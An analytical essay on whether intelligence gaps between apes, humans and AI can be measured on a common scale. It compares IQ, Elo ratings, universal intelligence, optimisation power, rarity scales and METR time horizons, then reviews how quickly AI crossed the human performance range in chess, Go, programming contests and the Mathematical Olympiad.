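In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. He thinks we would have no idea what it could do. It might not even have as much general intelligence as a normal adult, since it might have special methods for solving test questions and be good at little else. If we take the bell curve literally, about one person in 10<sup>39,000</sup> would score that high, and the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

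The physicist Stephen Hsu has made an estimate that sounds equally absurd but is better supported. Slate Star Codex reports his calculation that genetic engineering could in principle produce people "a hundred standard deviations above average" in intelligence. His idea is that thousands of genetic variants each raise or lower intelligence a little, and that their effects add up. In a simplified version, 10,000 variants have equal effects, and each person has an even chance of getting the good form of each one. The average person then has 5,000 good forms, and the standard deviation is half the square root of 10,000, or 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above the average, or 100 standard deviations.

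Hsu's figure measures how many favourable variants a person has. It would equal an IQ of 1,600 at 15 points per standard deviation, but Hsu doubted that IQ scores mean anything at that level. To treat the figure as a measure of ability, we have to assume that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond any combination that has ever existed.

IQ indicates how rare a level of intelligence is, but intelligence has no unit equivalent to the metre. For height, we can convert rarity into size. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so a man 100 standard deviations above average would be nearly nine metres tall. A man whose height is one in a million is about 2.08 metres tall, only 19% taller than average. We can't make this conversion for intelligence, so we can't tell whether a one-in-a-million mind is 19% ahead or many times ahead.

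### Chess ratings

Chess has a scale on which the size of a gap predicts results. In the system named after the physicist Arpad Elo, the expected score of a player in one game depends only on *d*, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. Three examples show how quickly it rises:

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player | Ratio of expected scores |
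|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | about 3 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 700 | 98% | 56 to 1 |

Chess ratings form an interval scale. If a federation added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, the predicted results would stay the same, so a player rated 2,800 isn't "twice as good" as one rated 1,400. The scale works because scoring ratios multiply. If Ana outscores Ben by 10 to 1 and Ben outscores Carl by 10 to 1, the formula predicts that Ana will outscore Carl by 100 to 1. This is an empirical claim, and it would be false if Carl had a style that Ana found difficult.

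Since only differences matter, every group of people who play only each other has its own zero. A player rated 2,000 on an isolated island might be stronger or weaker than a player rated 2,000 on the mainland, and we can't find out until islanders play mainlanders. Even then, we learn little about the size of the gap if one side always wins. If a program beats a grandmaster a hundred times in a row, the gap is probably more than 600 points, but it could be 1,500 or 3,000. We could connect the two through a chain of weaker programs, but we would be relying on the multiplication rule at every link. Apes don't play chess, so no such chain can connect them to human players.

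The size of the gap also depends on what counts as one contest. If two players are 200 rating points apart and there are no draws, the stronger one wins 76% of games but about 97% of matches of eleven games. If we computed ratings from matches instead of games, the same two players would be about 600 points apart.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that applies to any possible agent, whether animal, person or program. In 2007 they proposed this one:

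$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **π** is the agent, a rule for choosing actions on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The set **E** contains every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
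- **V** is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves the weight of that environment, so simple environments count for most.
- **Υ**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its rewards.

This puts apes, people and machines in one order, and the differences between their scores are meaningful because they are differences in expected reward. The highest possible score belongs to an ideal agent that Hutter called AIXI, so if a person scored more than half as much as AIXI, nothing could be twice as intelligent as that person. But nobody can find out what a person scores, because the formula covers infinitely many environments and no method can calculate K for all of them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026),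 a Google DeepMind report whose contributors include Legg and Hutter, uses the measure to argue that machine intelligence is a continuum, but defines superintelligence by what groups of human experts can do and not by a score.

A deeper problem with K is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or technically on the choice of *reference machine*. Suppose that on one reference machine, simulating chess takes a 10-bit program and simulating the search for food in a forest takes a 13-bit program, and that on another machine the lengths are swapped. Suppose also that one agent gets the full reward in chess and none in the forest, and another agent does the opposite. Counting only these two environments, the chess player is eight times as intelligent as the forager on the first machine and one eighth as intelligent on the second.

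Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer could run, there is a reference machine on which its score is as close as you like to the maximum. This machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment that gives high rewards as long as the agent behaves in one particular way, and no more rewards once it does anything else. On a suitable machine, a program that repeats a single action forever scores higher than any person who would do something different. A version of AIXI built for one reference machine can get nearly the lowest possible score on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that intelligence measured this way is entirely subjective.

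Genewein and colleagues reply that any reference machine can imitate any other using an interpreter, a program of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a constant to the length of each program, and theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant in the limit. But program length is an exponent in the formula, so an interpreter 1,000 bits long could change the weight of an environment by a factor of about 10<sup>301</sup>, enough to reverse almost any ranking.

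The DeepMind report acknowledges that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. It suggests gathering as much data as possible from sources that interest us, and mentions the option of counting only tasks of current or future human interest. Counting only those tasks would make the scores more relevant, but someone would have to choose the tasks and their weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raised the same difficulty about any single number for intelligence. One defence of the measure is that the reference machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs are contrived and no one would pick them in good faith. But there is no agreed definition of a natural reference machine that would rule them out.

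### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky proposed a different general measure in his 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power*. An agent shows its power by steering the world into a state that it wants and that would rarely come about by chance. To measure this, we list the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences, and find the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The optimisation power in bits is the number of times we have to halve the full set of outcomes to get down to that fraction:

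$$\text{optimisation power} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

Suppose a traveller wants to get to a railway station in a city ten kilometres square. If we divide the city into squares 10 metres on a side, the traveller could end up in any of a million squares. Reaching the right one is worth about 20 bits. A second traveller ends up in the hundredth-best square, which is worth about 13 bits. The gap is 7 bits, which means that the first traveller hit a target about a hundred times smaller.

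If we divide the same city into 100-metre squares, and the hundred best small squares make up one large square, both travellers are in the best of the 10,000 large squares. Each now has 13 bits, so the gap is zero, although neither has moved. Under Yudkowsky's definition, we can weight the outcomes instead of counting them, but then the result depends on the weights. We would also have to know what the agent wants, which is harder to find out for a gorilla than for a traveller.

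Bits have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one achievement is worth twice as many bits as another. But they measure how small the target is rather than how hard it is to hit. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion positions, so solving it is worth 65 bits. Copying out a twenty-digit number is worth 66 bits, and a child can do it. Yudkowsky wanted to divide the number of bits by the resources the agent uses, which would put the child even further ahead of someone solving the cube, because copying the number takes less time. He also wanted intelligence to mean success across many domains, which would rule out an agent that can only copy numbers. But we would then have to decide how much each domain counts.

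### How rare a success is among people

Researchers who test AI systems have looked for scales that don't change whenever a new model or test comes out. Zhou and colleagues built 18 of them, for abilities such as logical reasoning, kinds of knowledge such as natural science, and other things that make a question hard, such as its length. A language model grades each question on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. The team then measures how often an AI system succeeds at each level, and defines its ability on that scale as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

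As a rule of thumb, one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and one in a thousand at level 4. The language model Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, so it succeeded half the time on questions that about one person in 2,000 could answer. Because the levels are properties of the questions, a model's ability doesn't change when other models improve. The levels also pass the test of prediction, at least in part. They helped the team predict which questions a model would get right, even on benchmarks that it hadn't used to make the predictions. On those benchmarks, the levels worked much better than other methods.

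Zhou and colleagues intend these to be ratio scales, so that a question at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. This is hard to justify, because graders assign only whole numbers from 0 to 5, which are normally ordinal, and the spacing between levels comes from the rule of thumb that each level is ten times rarer than the one before.

Romero and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original scales, checked the rule against people's results on school and reasoning tests and found that it didn't hold. Going up one level made success about 32 times rarer for task length, 17 times for attention and 5 times for knowledge, but made hardly any difference for comprehension. Going up two levels therefore makes success about 1,000 times rarer for task length and about 26 times rarer for knowledge. If we count up from level 1 using the corrected figure for knowledge, Llama's score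 matches about one person in 200 instead of one in 2,000.

These corrections are uncertain too, because no test has a sample that represents the whole world. Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how many people worldwide would answer each question correctly, given the results of one group. As a check, they had the models estimate a test's overall results from those of a subgroup. The estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on one set of reasoning puzzles, but by 12 to 16 points on a school test taken in dozens of countries. On the school test, they also tracked the true results less closely than the subgroup's own scores did.

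Rarity is still a kind of rank, and the height example applies here too. A system that does what only one person in 2,000 can do isn't 2,000 times as able as an ordinary person. The anchor also stops working near level 11, where the rule of thumb implies that one person in ten billion would succeed, and there are fewer than ten billion people. Levels above that would have to be defined by something other than people.

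### How long a task takes a person

The most cited scale in arguments about AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* grades each task by how long it takes a human expert, then fits a curve to an AI system's successes and failures. The system's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve gives it an even chance of success. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system works on them. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

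*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) adds the latest figure from METR's update of 20 November.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
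| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

Faisal reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which makes it ten times longer each year.

Time is a ratio scale, so we can say that one horizon is four times as long as another. But using horizons to measure intelligence raises the same puzzle as using brain size. From GPT-4 to o1 the horizon grew by a factor of 10, or 36 minutes. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 it grew by a factor of 4, or 9 hours. The first increase is larger as a ratio, and the second is larger as a difference. METR's charts space doublings equally, which is sensible for forecasting because the doublings have come at a fairly regular pace. But this doesn't show that each doubling adds the same amount of intelligence.

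The estimates for the best models are also very imprecise. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In METR (2026), the notes on an enlarged set of tasks, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and the lengths of the others were estimates. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses longer tasks, but its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

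A system can't necessarily do every task shorter than its horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but 27 minutes at 80%. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

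Critics doubt that the tasks represent real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Naam cites data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, in which the tasks AI can do are much shorter than the charts imply. METR accepts much of this. It says that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, that its times fit a newcomer better than someone who knows the project, and that it expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. So "about a working week" applies to well-defined technical tasks whose answers a computer can check.

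The scale also doesn't include people. It measures models in human time, but nobody has measured the horizon of a human expert, who can work on one project for decades. We can say that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is several times Claude Opus 4.6's, but not how far either model is above or below us.

### What each measure can compare

To say that a machine is as far above us as we are above apes, we need to measure both gaps on the same interval scale. None of these measures lets us do that. EQ doesn't cover machines, and chess ratings and rarity scales don't cover apes. Universal intelligence covers apes, people and machines, but nobody can calculate it, and optimisation power gives a number only after someone has decided how to count outcomes. We can still measure the size of a gap on a particular task, such as chess, and use it to predict results on that task.

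| Measure | Ape | Person | Machine | What a gap tells us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encephalization quotient | 2.5 for a chimpanzee | 7.5 | Not applicable | Difference in relative brain size, with an unknown link to intelligence |
| IQ | Not applicable | Rank among people, up to about 195 | Can take the test, but has no rank in the population behind the scale | Difference in rank, spaced by convention |
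| Elo rating | None | Rating among the people they play | Rating, with a weak link to human ratings once the machine always wins | Expected score in one game |
| Universal intelligence | Has a score that nobody can calculate | Same | Same | Difference in expected reward, for one reference machine |
| Optimisation power | Can be worked out for one task if we know what the ape wants | Same | Same | How much smaller a target one agent hit, for one way of counting outcomes |
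| Rarity scales | None, since the tests are written | Share of people who succeed | Level at which it succeeds half the time | How much rarer success is among people, until the scale runs out of people |
| METR time horizon | None | Provides the ruler but has no score | About a working week in late 2026 | Ratio of human working times, for well-defined technical tasks |

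## How wide is the range of human ability?

On a single task such as chess, we can measure how much people differ and look up when machines passed them. This lets us test Yudkowsky's claim that an ordinary person and Einstein are close together on the scale of intelligence. The *human range* of a task runs from the weakest human performance to the strongest. If Yudkowsky is right, this range is narrow on tasks that depend on intelligence, and a machine that reaches the bottom of the range should reach the top soon afterwards.

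### Why the range might be narrow

Yudkowsky thinks the range is narrow mainly because human brains are so alike. On Read the Sequences, he calls the distance from the village idiot to Einstein "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* adds an argument from evolution. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, and about five million more to get to humans. Einstein needed no further evolution, because his brain came from random variation in structures that everyone has. The FAQ suggests a scale on which Einstein scores 100, an average person 98, the village idiot 90, a chimpanzee 60 and a rat 30.

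The evolutionary argument doesn't fit the FAQ's scale, which puts 30 points between a rat and a chimpanzee and another 30 between a chimpanzee and a village idiot. If years of evolution measured distance, the step from chimpanzees to humans would be a tenth as long as the step from rat-like creatures to chimpanzees.

The argument from similar brains is also incomplete. Katja Grace, who studies how AI is likely to develop, compares brains with bodies in AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*. All runners have nearly the same body plan, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

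Yudkowsky's claim matters mostly for its forecast that AI will cross the human range very quickly, perhaps in a day in Alexander's example. Go once looked like good evidence for that forecast. According to Slate Star Codex, the best Go program in 1997 won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a handicap of eleven stones. As late as September 2015, no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players, by four games to one.

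### How long machines took to cross it

Grace measures from an earlier point, when machines first played as well as a human beginner. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), she dates this to 1957, when a program played at a rating of about 800. Her endpoint is 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the best human, Garry Kasparov, was rated 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't show that it was the stronger player overall. By this measure, machines took about 49 years to get from beginner to champion level.

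The 1957 program also seems to have been the first that could play a complete game. If so, machines reached the level of a human beginner as soon as they could play at all, and human ability in chess starts near the bottom of the possible range.

Grace and her colleagues used the same method for Go (Grace, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*), draughts (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*) and the video game StarCraft (AI Impacts, 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*).

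| Game | Beginner level | Best human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | by 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | about 2019 (high professional) | about 21 |

The early dates are rough. Go programs of the 1980s didn't play in human tournaments, so their strength is an informed guess. In draughts, the program Chinook became champion in 1994 when Marion Tinsley withdrew with cancer after six draws. Chinook was close to his level but had never won a match against him. Still, errors of a few years wouldn't change the conclusion that progress through the human range took decades rather than days.

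Grace acknowledges that most of her examples are board games and that progress may go differently elsewhere. The best-known case of faster progress is ImageNet, a test in which programs identify what a photograph shows. AI Impacts found that programs took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

The time AI took to cross the human range in Go depends heavily on the starting point. AlphaGo went from its first win over a professional to the top in about half a year, but professionals are already far better than ordinary players. Yudkowsky's claim is about a range that starts at the village idiot, so Grace's lower starting point is fairer.

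### How close the best player is to perfect

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the writer Magnus Vinding uses chess ratings to compare the range of human ability with the room above it. A beginner might have a rating of 300, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would have a rating of about 3600. By these numbers, Carlsen is about 2,600 points above a beginner but only about 700 below the best possible machine. Yudkowsky's drawing shows the opposite, with the two humans almost touching and a huge space to the right.

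The best chess engines are already rated above 3600. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, which testers posted in early 2026, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3804 and the tenth-placed engine 3641. Carlsen was rated 2840 in March 2026, according to Chess.com's *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports top ratings of 3829 and 4101 on two lists for games that start from shuffled positions. The engine ratings aren't strictly comparable with Carlsen's, since engines play one another and every list sets its own zero point.

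The ceiling on chess ratings is probably somewhat higher than Vinding thought. *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of University at Buffalo seminar notes on chess statistics, estimates it by supposing that Stockfish 17 could score at least 25% against any opponent, even one that knew everything about the game. By the Elo formula, a player expected to score 25% is rated about 200 points below its opponent, so no opponent could be rated more than about 200 points above Stockfish 17. The notes give 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, expects the limit to be near 4000 because chess is a draw with good enough play, which means that even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who always finds the drawing move.

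If the ceiling is 4000, it is about 1,100 points above Carlsen's record instead of about 700. That is still less than half of the 2,600 points between a beginner and Carlsen, so Vinding's conclusion still holds. It is less striking if we start from an average club player, rated 1500, who is about 1,400 points below the record.

The rules of chess limit how well anyone can play, though, and nobody knows of a comparable limit on designing medicines or doing physics. Vinding himself says chess is a limited game that doesn't represent all relevant abilities. The ratings also don't cover apes, so they can't show that the human range is wide compared with the step from ape to human.

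### Twofold or tenfold

In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler, whose name is on the most widely used IQ tests, collected measurements of human abilities that have natural units, such as seconds or the number of items a person can remember. The best of every thousand people were often only two to three times as good as the worst, though there is no obvious reason why the ratio couldn't have been ten or a hundred. This supports the view that people are all much the same better than the similarity of their brains does, because it concerns what people can do.

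Output varies much more. Grace cites a 1957 study in which the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were the most numerous. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The people in both examples had already chosen the field and were probably above average at it.

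Shockley had an explanation that reconciles his finding with Wechsler's. To publish a paper, a researcher must complete about eight steps, such as finding a good problem, working on it well, recognising a result and writing it up. If the abilities needed for each step multiply, someone who is 50% better at every step produces 1.5<sup>8</sup>, or about 25, times as many papers. Small differences in the components of a skill can therefore lead to a large difference in the result.

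Chess is a sharper example. The Elo formula predicts that Carlsen, rated 2840, will score more than 2,000 points for every one scored by an average player rated 1500. Nobody thinks that his memory or speed of thought is 2,000 times as good. How far apart people are depends on whether we measure the components of ability or the results, and arguments about AI risk are mainly about results.

Few experiments measure apes and people on a scale with a natural unit. In one from the 1960s, animals and people had to learn to pick the odd one out of a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 attempts, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human group 138. The gap between the slowest and fastest human groups is larger than the gap between the chimpanzees and the children, in both absolute and relative terms. But this is a single old experiment, and its slowest humans were small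 children, so much of the gap between humans is due to age.

### Why might the human range be wide?

Alexander changed his mind when he saw Grace's data. On Slate Star Codex, he considers several ways to reconcile the data with how similar human brains are.

**Harmful mutations.** Grace's own explanation is that every generation brings new mutations that damage the brain slightly, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so everyone carries some. People would therefore differ in ability even if the basic design were very hard to improve. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* illustrates this with a hundred identical machines that make widgets. If someone breaks a different part in each, a few will stop, others will slow down or fail now and then, and the rest will carry on as before, even though the machines still have almost the same design.

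Beren (2025), in *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically*, doubts that general damage can fully explain differences in ability. Damage to something that all thinking relies on, such as the efficiency of neurons, should make a person worse at everything, but some people who are brilliant in many fields are bad at mathematics. Damage to different parts in different people would produce uneven talents, as it does in the widget machines, so mutations could explain both the general factor in test scores and the exceptions to it. Alexander has a different worry, that mutations can explain why an ordinary person falls short of Einstein but not why that gap should look large compared with the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person.

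Our brains weren't built for arithmetic or chess, and they may do both in a roundabout way. Alexander imagines a girl whose parents let her play only Minecraft on her $5,000 gaming computer. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of blocks in the game, and it does only a couple of operations per second. Similarly, our brains do very complicated calculations to catch a ball, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Small differences in how well people can redirect the brain's power to an unnatural task would then produce huge differences in performance.

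This works well for arithmetic. It also predicts a narrow human range for things our brains evolved to do. Alexander tests that prediction on driving, which mostly consists of recognising objects and moving around them. In 2017, self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers, which suggests a wide range here too. The test is imperfect, since our ancestors never had to judge a gap in traffic at high speed.

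A machine may spend years in the human range overall because it is far better than us at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or an animal on the road. For years after Deep Blue's victory, players could exploit positions that computers misjudged. Alexander thinks the weak point of this explanation is that it would be a coincidence for the average to fall so often between the worst and best humans.

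One of his readers suggested that the coincidence may come from our choice of contests. We hold contests between people and computers only where both sides have a chance, so nobody organises one in filling in spreadsheets or winning over voters. With that addition, this explanation fits the uneven abilities of today's language models better than any of the others.

Alexander's last suggestion is that Yudkowsky's drawing is wrong and the range of human ability is very wide. On an imaginary animal IQ scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 points would, at the same pace, need another 45 to reach Einstein. Alexander compares humans to whales, which account for most of the variation in animal size because being large was an advantage for them and evolution kept making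 them larger.

As a rough check, Alexander looks at brain volume. In a sample of 46 men it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. A chimpanzee's is 275 to 500, so the gap between the smallest of the men's brains and a chimpanzee's is about as large as the gap between the men's smallest and largest. This comparison makes the human range look wide because it starts from the smallest human brain. The middle of the men's range is nearly 900 cubic centimetres above the middle of the chimpanzees', twice the spread among the men. Alexander also says that brain volume is a poor guide to how well a particular person thinks, since a mutation can make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

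If the human range is vast, slow progress across it would give us a long time to prepare. But a vast range would also mean that evolution produced a large increase in intelligence quickly, so intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design works. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen.

### Performance, effort and training

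Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three quantities. *Performance* is how well a person or machine does a task. *Development effort*, which Grace distinguishes from performance, is how hard it is to build a machine that does the task that well. The effect of *training* is how much of a gap would disappear if both sides had the same practice.

The range of human performance on a task can be a poor guide to how much work it takes to build a machine that covers that range. A prodigy is far better at mental arithmetic than an ordinary person, but an engineer who can build a machine to match the ordinary person can match the prodigy with no extra work. Nearly all adults recognise everyday objects about equally well, yet computer scientists needed decades to build machines that could do it at all. So we can't conclude that AI will take long to cross the human range because people's performance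 varies widely, or that it will cross quickly because their brains are similar.

Effort can also be measured in several ways. The best chess programs on personal computers had 1631 points in 1984 and passed the strongest humans in 2005, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Over those 21 years, the computers' clock speed rose from 4 to 1,200 megahertz. Early chess programs checked every sequence of moves up to a fixed length, as one of Alexander's readers explains. Each extra move multiplies the number of sequences, so computers that became many times faster could look only slightly further ahead. Much of the 49 years in chess may therefore reflect how inefficient that method was. Friedel mentions AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and in 2017 could beat the strongest programs after about nine hours of training. Yudkowsky's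 forecast is wrong for chess if we count from the first program but right if we count from the start of AlphaZero's training.

Training matters most when we compare people. Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* argues that people differ much less in how fast they learn than in what they have learned, so the gap between Carlsen and someone who never plays is weak evidence about their intelligence. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald's 2014 meta-analysis, summarised in mkillah's *Becoming an expert*, found that deliberate practice accounted for 26% of the variance in performance at games, 21% in music, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Most of the difference between trained people must have other causes. These figures probably understate the effect of practice across the whole population, because such studies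 leave out people who never took up the activity.

*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* also considers a bolder claim, that most people could learn anything the best can learn if they really tried. It treats someone who studies hard and still can't learn calculus as having a "broken part", unlike undamaged people. But it concedes that few people, if any, are undamaged, so the claim that undamaged people are all alike is nearly impossible to test and tells us little about real people.

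Machines need far more practice than people do. AlphaGo played about a hundred million games to match Lee Sedol, who had played perhaps 50,000. Although it beat him, by that measure it learned much more slowly than he did.

### The record from 2022 to 2026

Contests with published human scores allow another test, on tasks closer to professional work than board games are. The website Codeforces runs programming competitions and ranks a large number of people by their results. In February 2022, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaCode had finished on average in the top 54% of entrants, about the level of the average contestant. A successor did better than about 85% of entrants in December 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached about the same level in September 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had a higher rating than 99.8% of competitors. At the world finals of the International Collegiate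 Programming Contest in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems, and the best human team solved eleven.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, and each country can enter up to six. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 within the normal time limit, which was enough for gold, but five students had perfect scores.

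| Test | Average contestant | Expert | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | February 2022 | December 2024 | September 2025 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | by July 2024 | July 2025 | not by July 2025 |

In programming, AI therefore took a little over three and a half years to get from the average contestant to the best team. But the average contestant is far better than the average person, who can't program at all. Counting from the first models that could write simple programs, around 2020 or 2021, it took four or five years.

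The human scores show that Grace is right about performance. IMO contestants are among the most talented students in their countries, yet their scores range from close to zero to 42. The average adult would score zero. Wechsler's ratios are still good evidence that people are alike in simple abilities, but they don't apply to achievement in difficult work.

The evidence on development effort is mixed. AI took longer to cross the human range than the day or month that people who relied on the drawing often expected. In 2025, Yudkowsky wrote that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism", and had been wrong about the time from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". But he added that the crossing had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He could also point to a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had given AI a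 lower chance than he did of winning gold at the IMO by 2025.

But the recent crossings were about ten times faster than the one in chess, so a forecast based on the decades in Grace's data would have been poor too. Someone who used her data in 2020 to predict programming contests would have expected AI to reach the best human level around 2050 or later. A shorter crossing doesn't mean the work was easier, because companies spent vastly more on computing power and researchers after 2022 than anyone ever spent on chess programs.

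People who still believe the narrow-range forecast can reply that progress beyond the ordinary human level is slow only because of how language models are trained. The models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and ordinary writing is much easier to collect than the work of geniuses. This could bring a model quickly to roughly the ordinary human level and then leave its developers to improve it bit by bit. A system that learned in a different way might still go from ordinary to brilliant in a single run, as AlphaZero did in chess. The steady lengthening of METR's time horizons is evidence against a sharp slowdown once models reached the ordinary human level, but it doesn't rule out a faster method.

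Models are trained on far more text than any person could read, so we can learn almost nothing from their progress about whether two people with the same practice would end up with similar ability. That evidence has to come from studies of human learners, and the figures on deliberate practice suggest that equal training would shrink the gaps between people but leave most of the difference.

The time AI takes to cross the human range could also change if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Grace notes that past rates would then be a weaker guide to how long the next crossing takes, although the width of the human range relative to the space below it would still matter.

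## What makes humans more capable than apes?

Chess ratings and olympiad scores measure differences among people, not between people and apes. Writers comparing humans with apes often confuse two gaps. The first is between a single ape and a single human, which psychologists can measure task by task in a laboratory. The second is between a community of chimpanzees and a civilisation of eight billion people with vaccines, courts and satellites. The gorilla problem is about the second gap, since no unaided person could have cleared the gorillas' forests. If most of that gap comes from knowledge people have built up over thousands of years, it is weak evidence for what a better brain can do by itself.

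Four cases help to take the two gaps apart:

- an ape, such as an adult chimpanzee
- a human without inherited knowledge, who has a normal adult brain but has learned nothing from other people, not even a language
- an educated human, who has learned a language, a trade and perhaps some science
- a society, in which millions of educated people know different things and depend on one another

An ape and a human without inherited knowledge differ in their brains. An educated human starts life with the same kind of brain as that human and differs only in having been taught by other people. A society adds more people and the division of labour. Nobody has tested a human without inherited knowledge, because raising a child that way would be monstrous. Researchers use substitutes such as toddlers, stranded explorers and early humans, all of whom had learned a good deal from others.

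### Brains and dates

A human brain weighs about 1.35 kilograms, more than three times as much as a chimpanzee's. Weight alone can't explain our abilities, since elephants and whales have larger brains. Elephants also have more neurons. The primatologist Frans de Waal, in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, says they have 257 billion, three times as many as we do, which puts our count at about 86 billion. But most of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. De Waal also cites anatomists who describe the human brain as a "linearly scaled-up primate brain", in which no area is disproportionately large. If neurons increase in step with weight, as this description implies, a chimpanzee has about 25 billion, and our main advantage is having more of them.

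The psychologist Daniel Povinelli (2004), in *Of apes & men*, thinks our brains also differ in design. He expects that the prefrontal cortex, which we use for planning, grew more than the rest of the brain. He also reports that the neuroscientist Todd Preuss found an arrangement of cells in the human visual cortex that chimpanzees lack, though it probably has more to do with seeing movement than with reasoning. Povinelli gives little weight to the figure that we share 98.6% of our DNA sequence with chimpanzees. Shared DNA is a poor measure of similarity in intelligence, since we may share half of our sequence with bananas.

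The dates matter as much as the anatomy.

| Event | Years ago |
|---|---|
| The human and chimpanzee lineages separate | 5 to 6 million |
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens* fossils | about 300,000 |
| Tropical foragers leave Africa and spread across the world | 50,000 to 60,000 |
| Some of their descendants live on the Arctic Ocean | about 30,000 |
| Farming begins | about 12,000 |
| Writing begins | about 5,000 |
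| Steam engines drive factories | about 250 |

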